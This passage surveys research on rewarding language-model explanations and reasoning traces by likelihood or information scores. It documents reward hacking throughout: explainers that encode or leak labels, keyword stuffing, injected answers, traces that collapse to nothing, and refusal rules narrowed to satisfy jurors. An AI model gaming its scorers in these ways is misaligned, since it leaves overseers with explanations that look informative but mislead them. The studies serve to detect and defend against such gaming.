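Some training runs periodically replace the reference model with the latest version of the explainer, which can weaken the effect of β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that optimising fully against k successive references has the same effect as dividing β by k. Ten such rounds at β = 0.1 therefore give the result in the 0.01 row of the table. In the paper's experiments, however, the resets gave better results on the true reward than a lower β did.

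Standardising the scores can also weaken the penalty. If the program divides each score by its group's standard deviation and then applies the penalty, this roughly multiplies β by that deviation. For the earlier group of three film-review texts, the deviation was about 0.07 nats, so a β set to 0.1 would act like 0.007, and the keyword would get the highest score after the penalty.

These figures describe an optimum that training may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a model that can't represent the ideal distribution exactly will, at small β, tend to collapse onto fewer and fewer high-reward outputs. Stopping early instead leaves the explainer nearer to its starting point. The natural language autoencoder is an encouraging case because it started from readable summaries and roughly doubled its fraction of variance explained without its explanations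 turning into a code.

### Explaining behaviour that the model hasn't seen

An explainer can't copy a target that it neither sees nor later writes in the same conversation. *Self-CTRL* applies this by asking a model in one conversation how it handles a certain kind of request and giving it a request of that kind in another. Neither conversation includes the text of the other. The reward is higher when the explanation and the response agree.

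Training can make a model's explanations and behaviour agree in two ways. *Explanation training* changes the explanations to fit the behaviour, and *behaviour training* changes the behaviour to fit the explanations. Mixed training does both. The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

The researchers first taught the model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. For 50 coins, the model also saw a short program that stated the probability. For the other 50, it saw only flips, and it learned to imitate their flips but couldn't state their probabilities.

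The researchers then applied explanation training to 40 of the flips-only coins. The model wrote ten candidate programs for a coin, and the reward for each was the average log-probability that its stated value p gave to a sequence of the model's own flips:

score = [ h log p + t log(1 − p) ] / (h + t)

where h and t count the heads and tails. If 70 of 100 flips are heads, stating 0.7 scores −0.611 nats, stating 0.5 scores −0.693 and stating 0.9 scores −0.765. The maximum is always at the observed frequency. For this kind of explanation, then, a false statement can't score as well as the accurate one, which is exactly what Šekrst and Geld say the autoencoder's objective fails to ensure.

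The results use R², which works like the fraction of variance explained and is negative when the stated probabilities are worse than giving every coin the average. Measured against the model's own flips, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins and reached 0.64 on ten coins held out of this training. A comparison model trained on the correct programs for all 90 other coins reached 0.62 on the same ten. The reward therefore taught the model to report something about itself about as well as training on correct programs did, without any labels for the 40 coins. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten held-out coins and one random seed, but the improvement is large.

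The scorer here is a formula, so training can't exploit biases in how a language model reads text, and the explanation is a single number with a fixed meaning. The experiment therefore cleanly demonstrates that the principle works, but it provides little evidence about explanations written in prose.

**Rules for refusing requests.** In the other setting, the model had to describe in two or three sentences of prose what it would and wouldn't write for a category of request, such as requests that involve personal information. Eight copies of Llama with different instructions then acted as jurors and judged whether an actual response complied with the rule. Four sets of instructions were based on moral theories such as utilitarianism, and the other four opposed those theories. The reward was the average probability the jurors gave to "Yes". The researchers expected the jurors to agree more when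 the rule was precise than when it was vague.

To test the rules, the researchers asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to predict whether the trained model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. They measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Subtracting the accuracy without the explanation matters because a language model acting as the predictor can bypass the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns. Explanation training raised the measure from −0.09 to 0.81. Gemini was right about 73% of the time without the rules, so its accuracy with them rose from about 71% to about 95%.

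In another test, Gemini read a rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse or accept if the rule was right. The model refused 92% of the requests it should have refused, up from 36%, and still accepted 99% of those it should have accepted. Gemini had no part in the reward, so the gain doesn't depend on quirks of the Llama jurors alone. This is good evidence that rules written for the Llama jurors also became more useful to Gemini.

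Behaviour training cut the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15% to 0.5%, but the measure of explanation quality fell to −0.29. This was partly because the model's refusals had become easier to predict without any explanation, which left less for the rules to add. Mixed training scored 0.66 on explanation quality, with an attack success rate of 3.5%.

### What the improved rules contained

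Some of the rules became accurate by becoming narrow. For example, one request asked for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise, and the model wrote it both before and after explanation training. Before training, the model's rule for this category prohibited statements about its own inner workings, and no juror thought the response complied. After training, the rule prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems, suicide methods and physical harm, and all eight jurors thought the response complied.

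The jurors had instructions to reject any rule on a different topic from the request. The new rule opens by naming the right category, which may have satisfied them. Its prohibitions have nothing to do with human control over AI, but the rule probably helps a reader predict the model, because it implies that the model will accept almost anything short of an atrocity. The rule's narrowness may also explain part of the rise in correct refusals, because a rule that forbids only extreme requests leads Gemini to write extreme requests, which a safety-trained model refuses anyway.

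Without safeguards, the objective led to worse explanations. Models often gave "be safe" as their principle for every category, which is consistent with nearly any response if the reader interprets safety loosely. The researchers responded by asking for specific criteria, keeping the categories distinct and using the divided jury. A model could also achieve perfect agreement by promising to refuse everything and then doing so, so they added a reward for engaging with requests whenever they trained behaviour.

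The researchers had wanted to use a likelihood in this setting too, with each juror estimating how probable a response was under the rule. But the estimates varied too little to train on, and the jurors tended to judge whether a response was good instead of whether the rule predicted it. *Self-CTRL* calls the switch to judging compliance its biggest limitation. Because of the switch, only the coin experiment trains on an information score in the strict sense. Compliance is a weaker standard because every response complies with a rule that permits everything, even though such a rule doesn't predict any particular response.

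Explanation quality improved little when the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, which accepts most requests. Its responses rarely tested what a rule prohibited, so vague and specific rules could score alike. The researchers recommend adding training requests near the boundary between refusal and acceptance.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result for trained explanations. Five models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, read a transcript and predicted how the explaining model would respond to altered versions of the input. Before training, explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B didn't improve these predictions. After training, they helped the weak predictors and hurt the strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific, and often wrong claims about what would change the behaviour. The training would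 have looked successful if it had been scored only with a weak predictor.

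## Do explanations written with the answer in view become keywords and leaks?

An explainer that knows the label can write it down, and in the film-review example this scored higher than an honest explanation. Researchers had found a related problem before they began training language models on likelihood gains. In that earlier work, the explainer was a *selector* that only picked a few words from a text, or a few pixels from an image, and a *predictor* tried to name the label from the selection alone. A selector can still reveal the label, even though it can't pass on the word "positive" unless the review contains it. The predictor can learn to infer the label from which words the selector picks, even when those words are irrelevant to the label.

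### Selections that signal the label

The selector and predictor usually learn together, so each adapts to the other. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call the resulting failure degeneration. In their simplest example, the selector picks the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. The predictor can then predict the label perfectly from a single word that doesn't explain it.

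They looked for the same failure in a selector that other researchers had published in 2016. They trained it to judge a beer's appearance from a few short snippets of each review, and it tended to pick colour words. Most of these reviews open with the colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a good rating and others to signal a bad one. Such a code would fit the training data but generalise badly, which is consistent with the selector's accuracy of 76.4% on reviews outside the training set, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full reviews. The evidence is indirect, though, because colour is also a real part of a beer's appearance.

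In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues had a classifier read the full review and pass its predicted label to the explainer, a selector that could pick 10% of the words. Annotators had marked which sentences were about appearance.

| Selector | Accuracy from the selected words | Selected words that came from sentences about appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the review | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Also sees the predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
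| Also sees the predicted label, with a check on the unselected words | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Giving the selector access to the label raised accuracy almost to the 87.6% that a model achieved with the whole review, but the selections became less relevant. On a harder dataset, which contained only sentences about appearance, a separate model could predict the rating from the words the selector had left out with 85.8% accuracy, close to the 87.0% achieved with the selected words. The selector was therefore leaving out most of the real evidence. In a review that said a beer looked "pretty gross" and resembled swamp water, the selector that knew the label picked a full stop, the word "looks" and two instances of "no".

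The check in the last row is a third model that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector loses reward unless this model does worse than the predictor by a set margin. Picking a full stop no longer works, because it leaves "pretty gross" unselected and the third model can predict the label from those words. Adding the check lowered accuracy by about one point. It has no obvious equivalent for an explainer that writes its own text, because there are no unselected words to check.

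### An evaluator that can't learn the code

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) found a more extreme case in images of handwritten digits. A selector showed its predictor a single pixel from each image, and the predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The pixel's value hardly mattered because its position could identify the digit. Each image has 784 pixel positions, and the selector needed only ten, one for each digit.

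They prove that a selector and predictor trained together will select at most one feature at the optimum if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the objective penalises every feature selected. The behaviour is therefore not an accident of training. Training that falls short of the optimum may look better, but only because it has failed to maximise the objective.

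Their test, EVAL-X, replaces the predictor with an evaluator trained on inputs in which each feature is hidden at random with probability one half, never on the selector's output. The pattern of missing features is therefore unrelated to the label, and the evaluator can learn only what the visible values imply. On the single-pixel selections, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. An evaluator retrained on the selections themselves wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it could have learned the code too.

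Jethani and colleagues then trained a selector with the same kind of evaluator as its scorer, a method they call REAL-X. Its selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own scorer and 86.7% with EVAL-X. Two methods with co-trained predictors had similar accuracy with those predictors, but only 50.3% and 56.9% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the runner-up had 2.29. The radiologists had no part in the training, so their preference is good evidence that using a scorer that couldn't learn the selector's conventions led to better explanations.

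Training the selector and predictor together can also hide a fact that a decision depended on. When a patient has chest pain, doctors look at heart imaging if a blood marker called troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may tell them more if it is normal. A selector can show only the heart imaging, because the predictor can infer from that choice that troponin was abnormal. The explanation then omits the troponin result, which a human reader would badly want to know. In synthetic data where one feature similarly determined which others mattered, REAL-X always selected that feature, whereas the co-trained methods selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases.

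### How label-typical words pass the test

EVAL-X can detect an explanation that encodes the label in a pixel or a full stop, because neither predicts the label on its own. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) got past this check by using words that do predict it. They count an explanation as encoding if it depends on the predicted label and on nothing else about how the model reached its prediction. They built two explainers that encode in this sense and tested them on film reviews labelled positive or negative.

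**Label-typical words.** For every word in the training set, they divided its frequency in reviews with one label by its frequency in reviews with the other. To explain a new prediction, they took the predicted label and listed the words in the review with the highest ratio for that label. The classifier itself was right 92.5% of the time. EVAL-X's accuracy on these lists, averaged over five evaluators trained from different random seeds, rose with their length:

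| Words listed | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than ten points as detection, so a single word was detected but lists of ten or more words were not.

**Queries to the evaluator.** If a single word from a review makes EVAL-X output the desired label, someone with a copy of EVAL-X can find that word by trying each one in turn, then present it as the explanation. To do without an exact copy, Hsia and colleagues trained substitutes on the same data with different random seeds. Words chosen by a vote of four substitutes gave the real evaluator an accuracy of 80% with ten words, 83% with fifty and 91% with a hundred.

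With a single substitute, average accuracy stayed between 81% and 83% at every length, but the standard deviation across four evaluators was 10 to 13 points. An exploit found on one scorer therefore usually worked on a retrained copy, but not reliably. The copies shared an architecture and a training set, so these results provide little evidence about whether the exploit would work on a different kind of model.

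The label-typical lists have some value. If a review contains "superb" and "masterpiece", those words are evidence that it is positive, and EVAL-X correctly scores them as informative. But the list is misleading because the explainer would have produced an equally convincing one for the opposite label.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make this precise. An explanation encodes the label if the explainer's choice of what to show adds predictive power to the values shown:

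P(label | values shown, explainer chose to show them) ≠ P(label | values shown)

Suppose 70% of reviews containing "slow" are negative, 70% of those containing "moving" are positive, and reviews containing both words are equally likely to be negative or positive. For reviews with both words, an explainer that has access to the label shows only "slow" when the review is negative and only "moving" when it is positive. EVAL-X then gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 every time, so its accuracy on these reviews is 100%. A reader who saw both words would do no better than chance. The extra accuracy comes entirely from the explainer's choice of word, which raises the EVAL-X score even though EVAL-X has not learned any code.

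Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X and two other scores, ROAR and FRESH, don't rank explanations that avoid encoding above those that encode, and they propose a score, STRIPE-X, that does. They also prompted a language model to explain the sentiment of texts without encoding, and used STRIPE-X to find that its explanations encoded anyway. Nobody had trained that model on an information score. Rewarding explanations for predicting the label would probably make this one-sided selection of evidence more common.

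Hsia and colleagues also inflated a second pair of scores, from the ERASER benchmark, without changing the explanations. One of them, comprehensiveness, measures how much deleting the highlighted words lowers a classifier's confidence. They gave the classifier a detector that recognises texts with missing words and sets the confidence to nearly zero. For one explanation method the score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although predictions and highlights on normal reviews stayed the same. With the detector, even random highlights beat every method without it on the two ERASER scores combined. A self-scoring explainer could raise its reward in a similar way.

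### Taking leaked credit out of the score

Banning free-text explanations from stating the label would rule out most good ones. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimate that 85% of the human explanations for a set of common-sense questions give the answer away. The share is about 97% for a set of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

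Their metric, leakage-adjusted simulatability or LAS, keeps such explanations but limits their weight. A scorer tries to predict the model's answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone and from both. If it succeeds with the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The metric then averages the improvement over the question alone within each group and gives the two groups equal weight:

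LAS = ½ (average improvement, leaking) + ½ (average improvement, non-leaking)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. The scorer's accuracy rises by 40 points on those 90 and falls by 20 points on the other ten, which mislead it. The ordinary average improvement is 34 points, while LAS is 10.

On the common-sense questions, the correction reversed the ranking of human explanations and those from a model that saw its own answer before explaining it. The model's explanations brought the scorer's accuracy to 92.3%, compared with 90.1% for the human ones. But the model's LAS was −1.3 points and the humans' was 14.7, so by this measure most of its explanations' apparent usefulness came from revealing the answers. Another model wrote a separate explanation for every possible answer, each with that answer in view, and still reached an LAS of 10.3.

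The LAS formula has three weaknesses. It still gives credit for some leaks, because an explanation that only states the label counts as an improvement within the leaking group whenever the scorer would have answered wrongly from the question alone. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined. If 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score.

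The leak detector also misses many leaks. Three of the authors did the scorer's task themselves on 600 examples. Of the 214 explanations that the automatic test had passed as non-leaking, 87 gave the answer away to a human. Crowdworker ratings wouldn't have caught the problem either, because leaking was the strongest predictor of a high rating. This may only mean that good explanations usually mention the answer.

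Hase and colleagues then trained on a stand-in for the metric. The explainer gained reward when the scorer predicted the answer from question and explanation together, and lost reward when the explanation alone sufficed:

reward = α · q(y | x, z) − (1 − α) · q(y | z)

The scorer trained alongside the explainer, which also continued to learn from human explanations. The experiment used two training methods, each on two explainers and two datasets. The more stable method passes approximate gradients from the scorer back to the explainer. For the answer-aware model on common-sense questions, it cut the share of leaking explanations from 85.6% to 75.2% and raised LAS from −1.3 to 3.1. That rise wasn't statistically significant, and only one of the method's four changes in LAS was. The other method, reinforcement learning, which recent work uses, was unstable. It lowered the same model's LAS to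 −9.2 and the scorer's accuracy from 92.3% to 77.5%. The models were small by current standards. Every run included the leak penalty, so the experiment can't show how much leaking the penalty prevented.

The penalty can also favor a leak that only works next to the question over both a bare keyword and an honest explanation. With α at one half, a bare keyword gets no reward, because the scorer gives the answer the same probability with and without the question. If there are three options and the explainer writes "it's the second option", the scorer gives the answer a probability of 1 when it can see the options and one third when it can't, so the reward is 0.33. An honest explanation that brings the probability to 0.85 with the question and 0.6 without it gets only 0.125.

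Two later metrics, REV and RORA, take different routes. REV puts the label into the baseline. Its comparison text is a vacuous sentence that merely joins the question and the label, and an explanation earns credit only for what it adds to that sentence:

credit = log q(y | sentence, explanation) − log q(y | sentence)

Restating the label should add nothing to an explanation's score. But a scorer good enough to copy the label from the sentence has no uncertainty left, so even an excellent explanation can't add anything. REV therefore works only to the extent that its scorer fails to use the label it is given, and in that case an explanation that repeats the label more plainly can also earn credit.

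RORA tries to make the scorer ignore leaks. It first trains a small model to predict labels from explanations, and treats the words that model relies on most as possible leaks. It then creates versions of the explanations with those words changed, and trains the final scorer to depend on what stays predictive across versions. This removes credit for crude keywords, but it assumes that leaks are easy for a small model to use and reasons are not. The small model can miss a subtle hint. It can also rely on a real reason. In the film-review example, the honest explanation mentions that the reviewer recommends the film, and a small model would pick up "recommends" at once, although it is the best reason available.

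### Keyword stuffing in a recommender system

The clearest published case of keyword stuffing comes from restaurant recommendations. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information*, started with models trained to write short explanations by imitating customer reviews. Such models tend to write praise whatever the rating, so they used reinforcement learning to increase the mutual information between the explanation and either the rating or a chosen feature of the restaurant, such as its sauce. The explainer received the rating or the feature as input, so it had the answer in view.

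The scorer was a small network that estimated mutual information from a numerical encoding of the sentence, and its training continued in alternation with the explainer's. When information was the only reward, the text became incoherent. The table gives results on Yelp reviews for the version trained on ratings. An information score of 1 means the text fully determines the rating.

| Reward | Information score | Overlap with real reviews (BLEU-1) | Example |
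|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.31 | 10.9 | |
| Information only | 1.00 | 7.2 | "Food awesome food amazing amazing delicious delicious" |
| With a KL penalty | 0.69 | 9.7 | "Amazing food" |
| With a KL penalty and an entropy bonus | 0.94 | 12.9 | "The food is amazing and the service is top notch" |

The version trained on features wrote "Sauce sauce good and sauce sauce great sauce sauce" when information was its only reward. A KL penalty stopped the repetition but made the explanations very short, because each additional word can increase the divergence from the reference model. An entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable wording, made the sentences longer again. Training on features also required adjusting the weights of the three rewards continually. With fixed weights, the entropy term fluctuated sharply and the example output shrank to "The sauce was great".

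Making the text readable lowered the scores only slightly. The final version kept 94% of the maximum score for ratings, and for features its estimated information was 3.10, compared with 3.22 for the version that repeated "sauce". A high score therefore did not require unreadable text, which training produced when nothing else constrained the language.

People also found the final explanations useful. Twenty-five participants read explanations for pairs of restaurants and picked the better one. When the system's predicted ratings were four stars apart, participants agreed with the system 94% of the time, compared with 51% for explanations from the same model before this training. For pairs one star apart, the figures were 68% and 31%.

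However, this test rewards the same thing as the training. "The food is amazing" restates a five-star rating, and participants who read it could recover the rating without learning why the system predicted it. The explanations still leaked the rating after training, but more fluently. That may be enough for a customer who wants to know how good a restaurant is supposed to be. There is a stronger case that the version trained on features became more informative, because a sentence about sweet sauce gives the reader information that a star rating doesn't. Participants rated its informativeness at 3.9 out of 5, up from 3.2 before the training, but the study didn't check whether the sauce was actually sweet.

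The scorer's only prior information about what a sensible explanation looks like came from its sentence encoder and its initial training on reviews. A frozen language model might give the repeated words lower scores, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test one.

### A penalty on injected answers

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) penalises leaks directly in an experiment on mathematics problems, with a language model as the judge. A model called the refiner rewrites a question so that other, frozen models can solve it more easily. The refiner earns a reward when the solver's final answer is correct. It doesn't receive the reference answer, but it can work out an answer itself and put it in the rewritten question, which would raise the reward without making the question any clearer.

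To detect this, a judge model measures the *perplexity* of the reference answer y\*, which is the inverse of the average probability it gives each token. For an answer of L tokens and a question q,

PPL(y\* | q) = exp( −(1/L) log P(y\* | q) )

The penalty applies when the original question x has a much higher perplexity than the rewritten question x′:

PPL(y\* | x) / ( PPL(y\* | x′) + ε ) > τ

ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and τ is the tolerance. Suppose the judge gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.05 after the original question, which is a perplexity of 20. A clearer question might raise the probability to 0.08, for a ratio of 1.6. A question that contains the answer might raise it to 0.9, for a ratio of 18. Any tolerance between 1.6 and 18 would separate the two questions.

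Apart from ε, the logarithm of this ratio is the likelihood gain per answer token. Zhou and colleagues penalize large values of this quantity, which other groups use as a reward. The two uses are compatible because the judge predicts the answer immediately, whereas the solver reasons first. An injected answer helps immediately, while a clearer question should help mostly after some reasoning. This implies that a likelihood gain measured without intermediate reasoning gives leaks especially high scores.

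In practice, the boundary between clarifying a question and solving it is blurred. One example question asks for the sum of all multiples of 3 between 100 and 200. The refiner rewrote it to ask for the sum of an arithmetic series that starts at 102, ends at 198 and has a common difference of 3. This clarifies the question, but it also does the first step of the solution. With a fixed tolerance, the refiner can do such work freely until the answer becomes too easy to predict.

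When the researchers removed the penalty, accuracy on validation problems rose quickly early in training and declined later, which they interpret as reward hacking. The table shows the final accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. The training did not use the Llama model or the largest Qwen model.

| Solver | Problem set | Supervised training only | Full method | Without the leak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
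| Qwen3-0.6B | MATH-500 | 50.7% | 54.4% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM-Plus | 50.4% | 61.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 48.6% | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Plus | 68.5% | 71.8% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 78.7% | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GSM-Plus | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.8% |

The penalty helped in every row, but only by 0.6 to 2.2 points. Zhou and colleagues warn that a refiner that leaks answers will fail catastrophically with unfamiliar solvers. But their refiner without the penalty beat the version that had only supervised training, even with the two unfamiliar solvers, possibly because it had to solve a problem before it could leak the answer, which is much harder than copying a label from the prompt. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of leaking, since a correct injected answer raises it and a wrong one lowers it. Counting the rewritten questions that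 contained an answer, with and without the penalty, would have settled how much the refiner leaked.

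## Reasoning traces rewarded for making a reference answer likely

An explainer that sees only the question can't copy the reference answer into its reasoning trace. In 2025 several groups replaced answer checkers with the probability of the reference answer given the trace. An answer checker is a program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Checkers work for numbers and for code with tests, but not for proofs or essays, while the probability can be computed for any dataset of questions and answers.

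### Turning the probability into a reward

In most of these methods, the explainer is also the scorer. Let p₁, …, p_L be the probabilities it gives to the L tokens of the reference answer, each given the question, the trace and the earlier answer tokens. Their product P is the probability of the whole answer.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses P itself as the reward, in a method called VeriFree. If only one wording of the answer counts as correct, P equals the average reward a checker would give if the model sampled many answers after the same trace. The updates are therefore the same on average as in training with such a checker, but less noisy because no answer has to be sampled. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, VeriFree raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a model as the checker reached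 65.9%. The average response also grew from 613 to 776 tokens. The training data contained only answers of fewer than seven tokens.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replace the product with an average and subtract the same average computed without a trace:

reward = (p₁ + … + p_L) / L − (the same average with no trace), limited to the range 0 to 1

They average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them because a single unlikely token, such as a synonym, can make the product very small. If the token probabilities change from (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) to (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), the product rises fivefold while the average moves from 0.54 to 0.55. When they trained on the likelihood of the whole sequence instead, accuracy on the science questions of TheoremQA fell from 55.4% to 33.5%. They also compared the score with human judgments of correctness on 50 prompts from each of two datasets.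 Even when a model with only 0.5 billion parameters computed it, the score separated right from wrong responses better than a model trained as a checker. The responses in that test came from a model that hadn't been trained on this score, so the test can't show how reliable the score remains once an explainer is trained to raise it.

The plain log-probability reward is log P, which some runs divide by L. JEPO, the method of Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, takes the logarithm after averaging over a group of G traces:

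group reward = log [ (P₁ + … + P_G) / G ]

Each trace's credit is this value minus the value computed from the other traces alone. In a group of four, a trace that makes the answer impossible gets a penalty of only log(4/3), about 0.29 nats, whereas the penalty under plain log-probability has no limit.

*NOVER* (2025) uses a perplexity adjusted for the length of the trace, where lower is better:

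reasoning perplexity = exp( −log P / (L · N) ), with N = 1 + log(trace length)

The program ranks the traces in each group by this number and bases the reward on the rank.

The choice matters most for long answers. Suppose a good trace raises the probability of every answer token from 0.50 to 0.55.

| Reward | 3-token answer | 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | 0.125 → 0.166 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ → 1 × 10⁻⁵² |
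| Average token probability (as in RLPR) | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| Log-probability | −2.08 → −1.79 | −138.6 → −119.6 |

For the long answer, the good trace raises the reference's log-probability by 19 nats, making the reference hundreds of millions of times more likely. But both raw probabilities are so close to zero that training on the difference between them has no effect. Dividing by the group's standard deviation could magnify the differences, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers this small to zero. Even with exact arithmetic, the best trace in a group would usually get nearly all the credit.

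### Results on short and long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Two of their datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), had short answers that a program could check. The other two, Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs), had about 50,000 examples each, with long answers that no program could check. The baselines were reinforcement learning with an exact-match checker and supervised training to predict the answer from the question without a reasoning trace.

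On the checkable problems, the rewards based on the reference answer did about as well as the checker. The table gives accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Model and dataset | Checker | Probability | Average probability | Log-probability | Supervised, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9% | 56.5% | 57.4% | 56.8% | 18.3% |
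| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6% | 31.8% | 30.8% | 32.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3% | 38.7% | 39.2% | 37.9% | 11.5% |

The differences among the first four columns are small, and each figure averages only two runs. Training with a log-probability reward had a clearer effect on confidence. Raising the correct answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 barely changes a probability reward but adds 4.6 nats to a log-probability reward, so the model learns not to be confidently wrong. For Llama on MATH, the perplexity of the reference answer was 2.2 after log-probability training and 13.9 after training with the checker. The drawback is that the log-probability model spreads probability over more answers. When it sampled answers at random instead of taking the most likely tokens, its accuracy was 34.7%, compared with 41.4% for the model trained with the checker.

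With long answers, rewarding probability mostly failed to improve the model, as expected from the arithmetic. Rewarding log-probability gave almost exactly the same results as supervised training, and the reasoning traces nearly disappeared.

| Model and dataset | Perplexity before | After log-probability | After supervised training | Trace tokens before | Trace tokens after log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
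| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 | 9 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 | 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 | 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 | 17 |

These counts include about five formatting tokens, so some traces were practically empty. Averaging the token probabilities also shortened the traces, to between 9 and 15 tokens. JEPO left slightly longer traces on Llama's proofs, at 34 tokens. On the checkable problems, log-probability training shortened the traces at first, but they later grew longer again. Qwen's traces on DeepScaleR ended at 533 tokens, up from 218.

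### Why the traces shrank

Kwiatkowski and colleagues have a partial explanation. They used the untrained Llama model to generate 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions, then measured how trace length was related to the log-probability of the right answer. For both proofs and MATH, longer traces for the same question tended to go with a less likely right answer. Training compares traces for the same question, so it initially favours the shorter ones. With plain probability on MATH, the average relation was slightly positive, and trace length did not dip at first.

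This explains why the decline started but not why only some traces recovered. One suggestion is that useful long traces take longer to learn, because the reward doesn't show which of several hundred tokens helped. But the researchers point out that forcing traces to stay long should then have worked, and it didn't. They also suggest that a model can reason internally while writing a long answer, whereas a three-token answer is too short for that.

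They tried several ways to keep the traces:

- **A stronger KL penalty** kept the traces longer, but the reference answers became less likely.
- **A penalty for short traces** charged the model for every token below a threshold of 100 to 500. They set the charge to cancel roughly what the model had gained by shrinking its traces. This had the same cost.
- **A warm start** trained the model to predict reference answers after its own traces, without training the traces themselves. Traces then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched supervised training.

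### Gaming or a correct finding

Deleting the traces was a real improvement by this measure and didn't exploit an error in the scorer. It still resembles gaming, because the model earned a high reward while dropping the behaviour the researchers wanted to train. The untrained model assigned the correct answer a higher probability straight after the question than after a trace it had generated, so the original traces had a negative likelihood gain compared with having no trace. An empty trace has a gain of about zero. The rest of the rise in log-probability probably came from the supervised part of the update, which trains the model to predict the reference answer. That would explain why the final perplexities agree so closely.

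Results on the checkable problems support this reading. Models with traces were about three times as accurate on these problems as models trained to answer directly, and their traces stayed at 300 to 500 tokens under the same reward. Traces disappeared only on datasets where they brought no measurable benefit.

That finding is specific to the target and the amount of training. The scorer predicts each token of a reference proof from all the earlier ones, which already show the proof's approach by the middle, so a plan in the trace adds little. A trace that led to a different valid proof could even lower the score. NOVER's results suggest that traces can help with free-form answers when the answers are graded for correctness. On questions from the Natural Reasoning dataset, excluding those with very short reference answers, a language model judged 38.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct after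 training with NOVER, compared with 27.5% after supervised training on the same 2,000 examples.

Tang and colleagues also got better results on proofs using JEPO. Their Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both gave unseen proofs a higher likelihood than models trained with supervision did. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that this training ran about ten times longer than theirs, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Short runs with small models may therefore have ended before traces became useful. But Tang and colleagues measured only likelihood on these proofs, so it isn't clear whether their models would write better ones.

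### A scorer that no longer fits its explainer

The experiments in *NOVER* produced the opposite failure, traces that grow without limit. The scorer starts as a copy of the explainer. If the copy stays frozen while the explainer changes, it scores traces unlike any it would generate itself. *NOVER* uses "curse of proxy" to mean the danger that an imprecise stand-in for the true reward leads to reward hacking.

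When the researchers trained with only a format reward and the reasoning reward, runs failed in one of two ways. In a *reasoning explosion*, the output became overlong and garbled and broke the required format. In a *reasoning collapse*, the model wrote almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the problem's academic subject. The researchers attribute both failures to the growing mismatch between scorer and explainer.

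Their main fix is to move the scorer part of the way towards the explainer every 100 steps:

new scorer weights = 0.9 × old scorer weights + 0.1 × explainer weights

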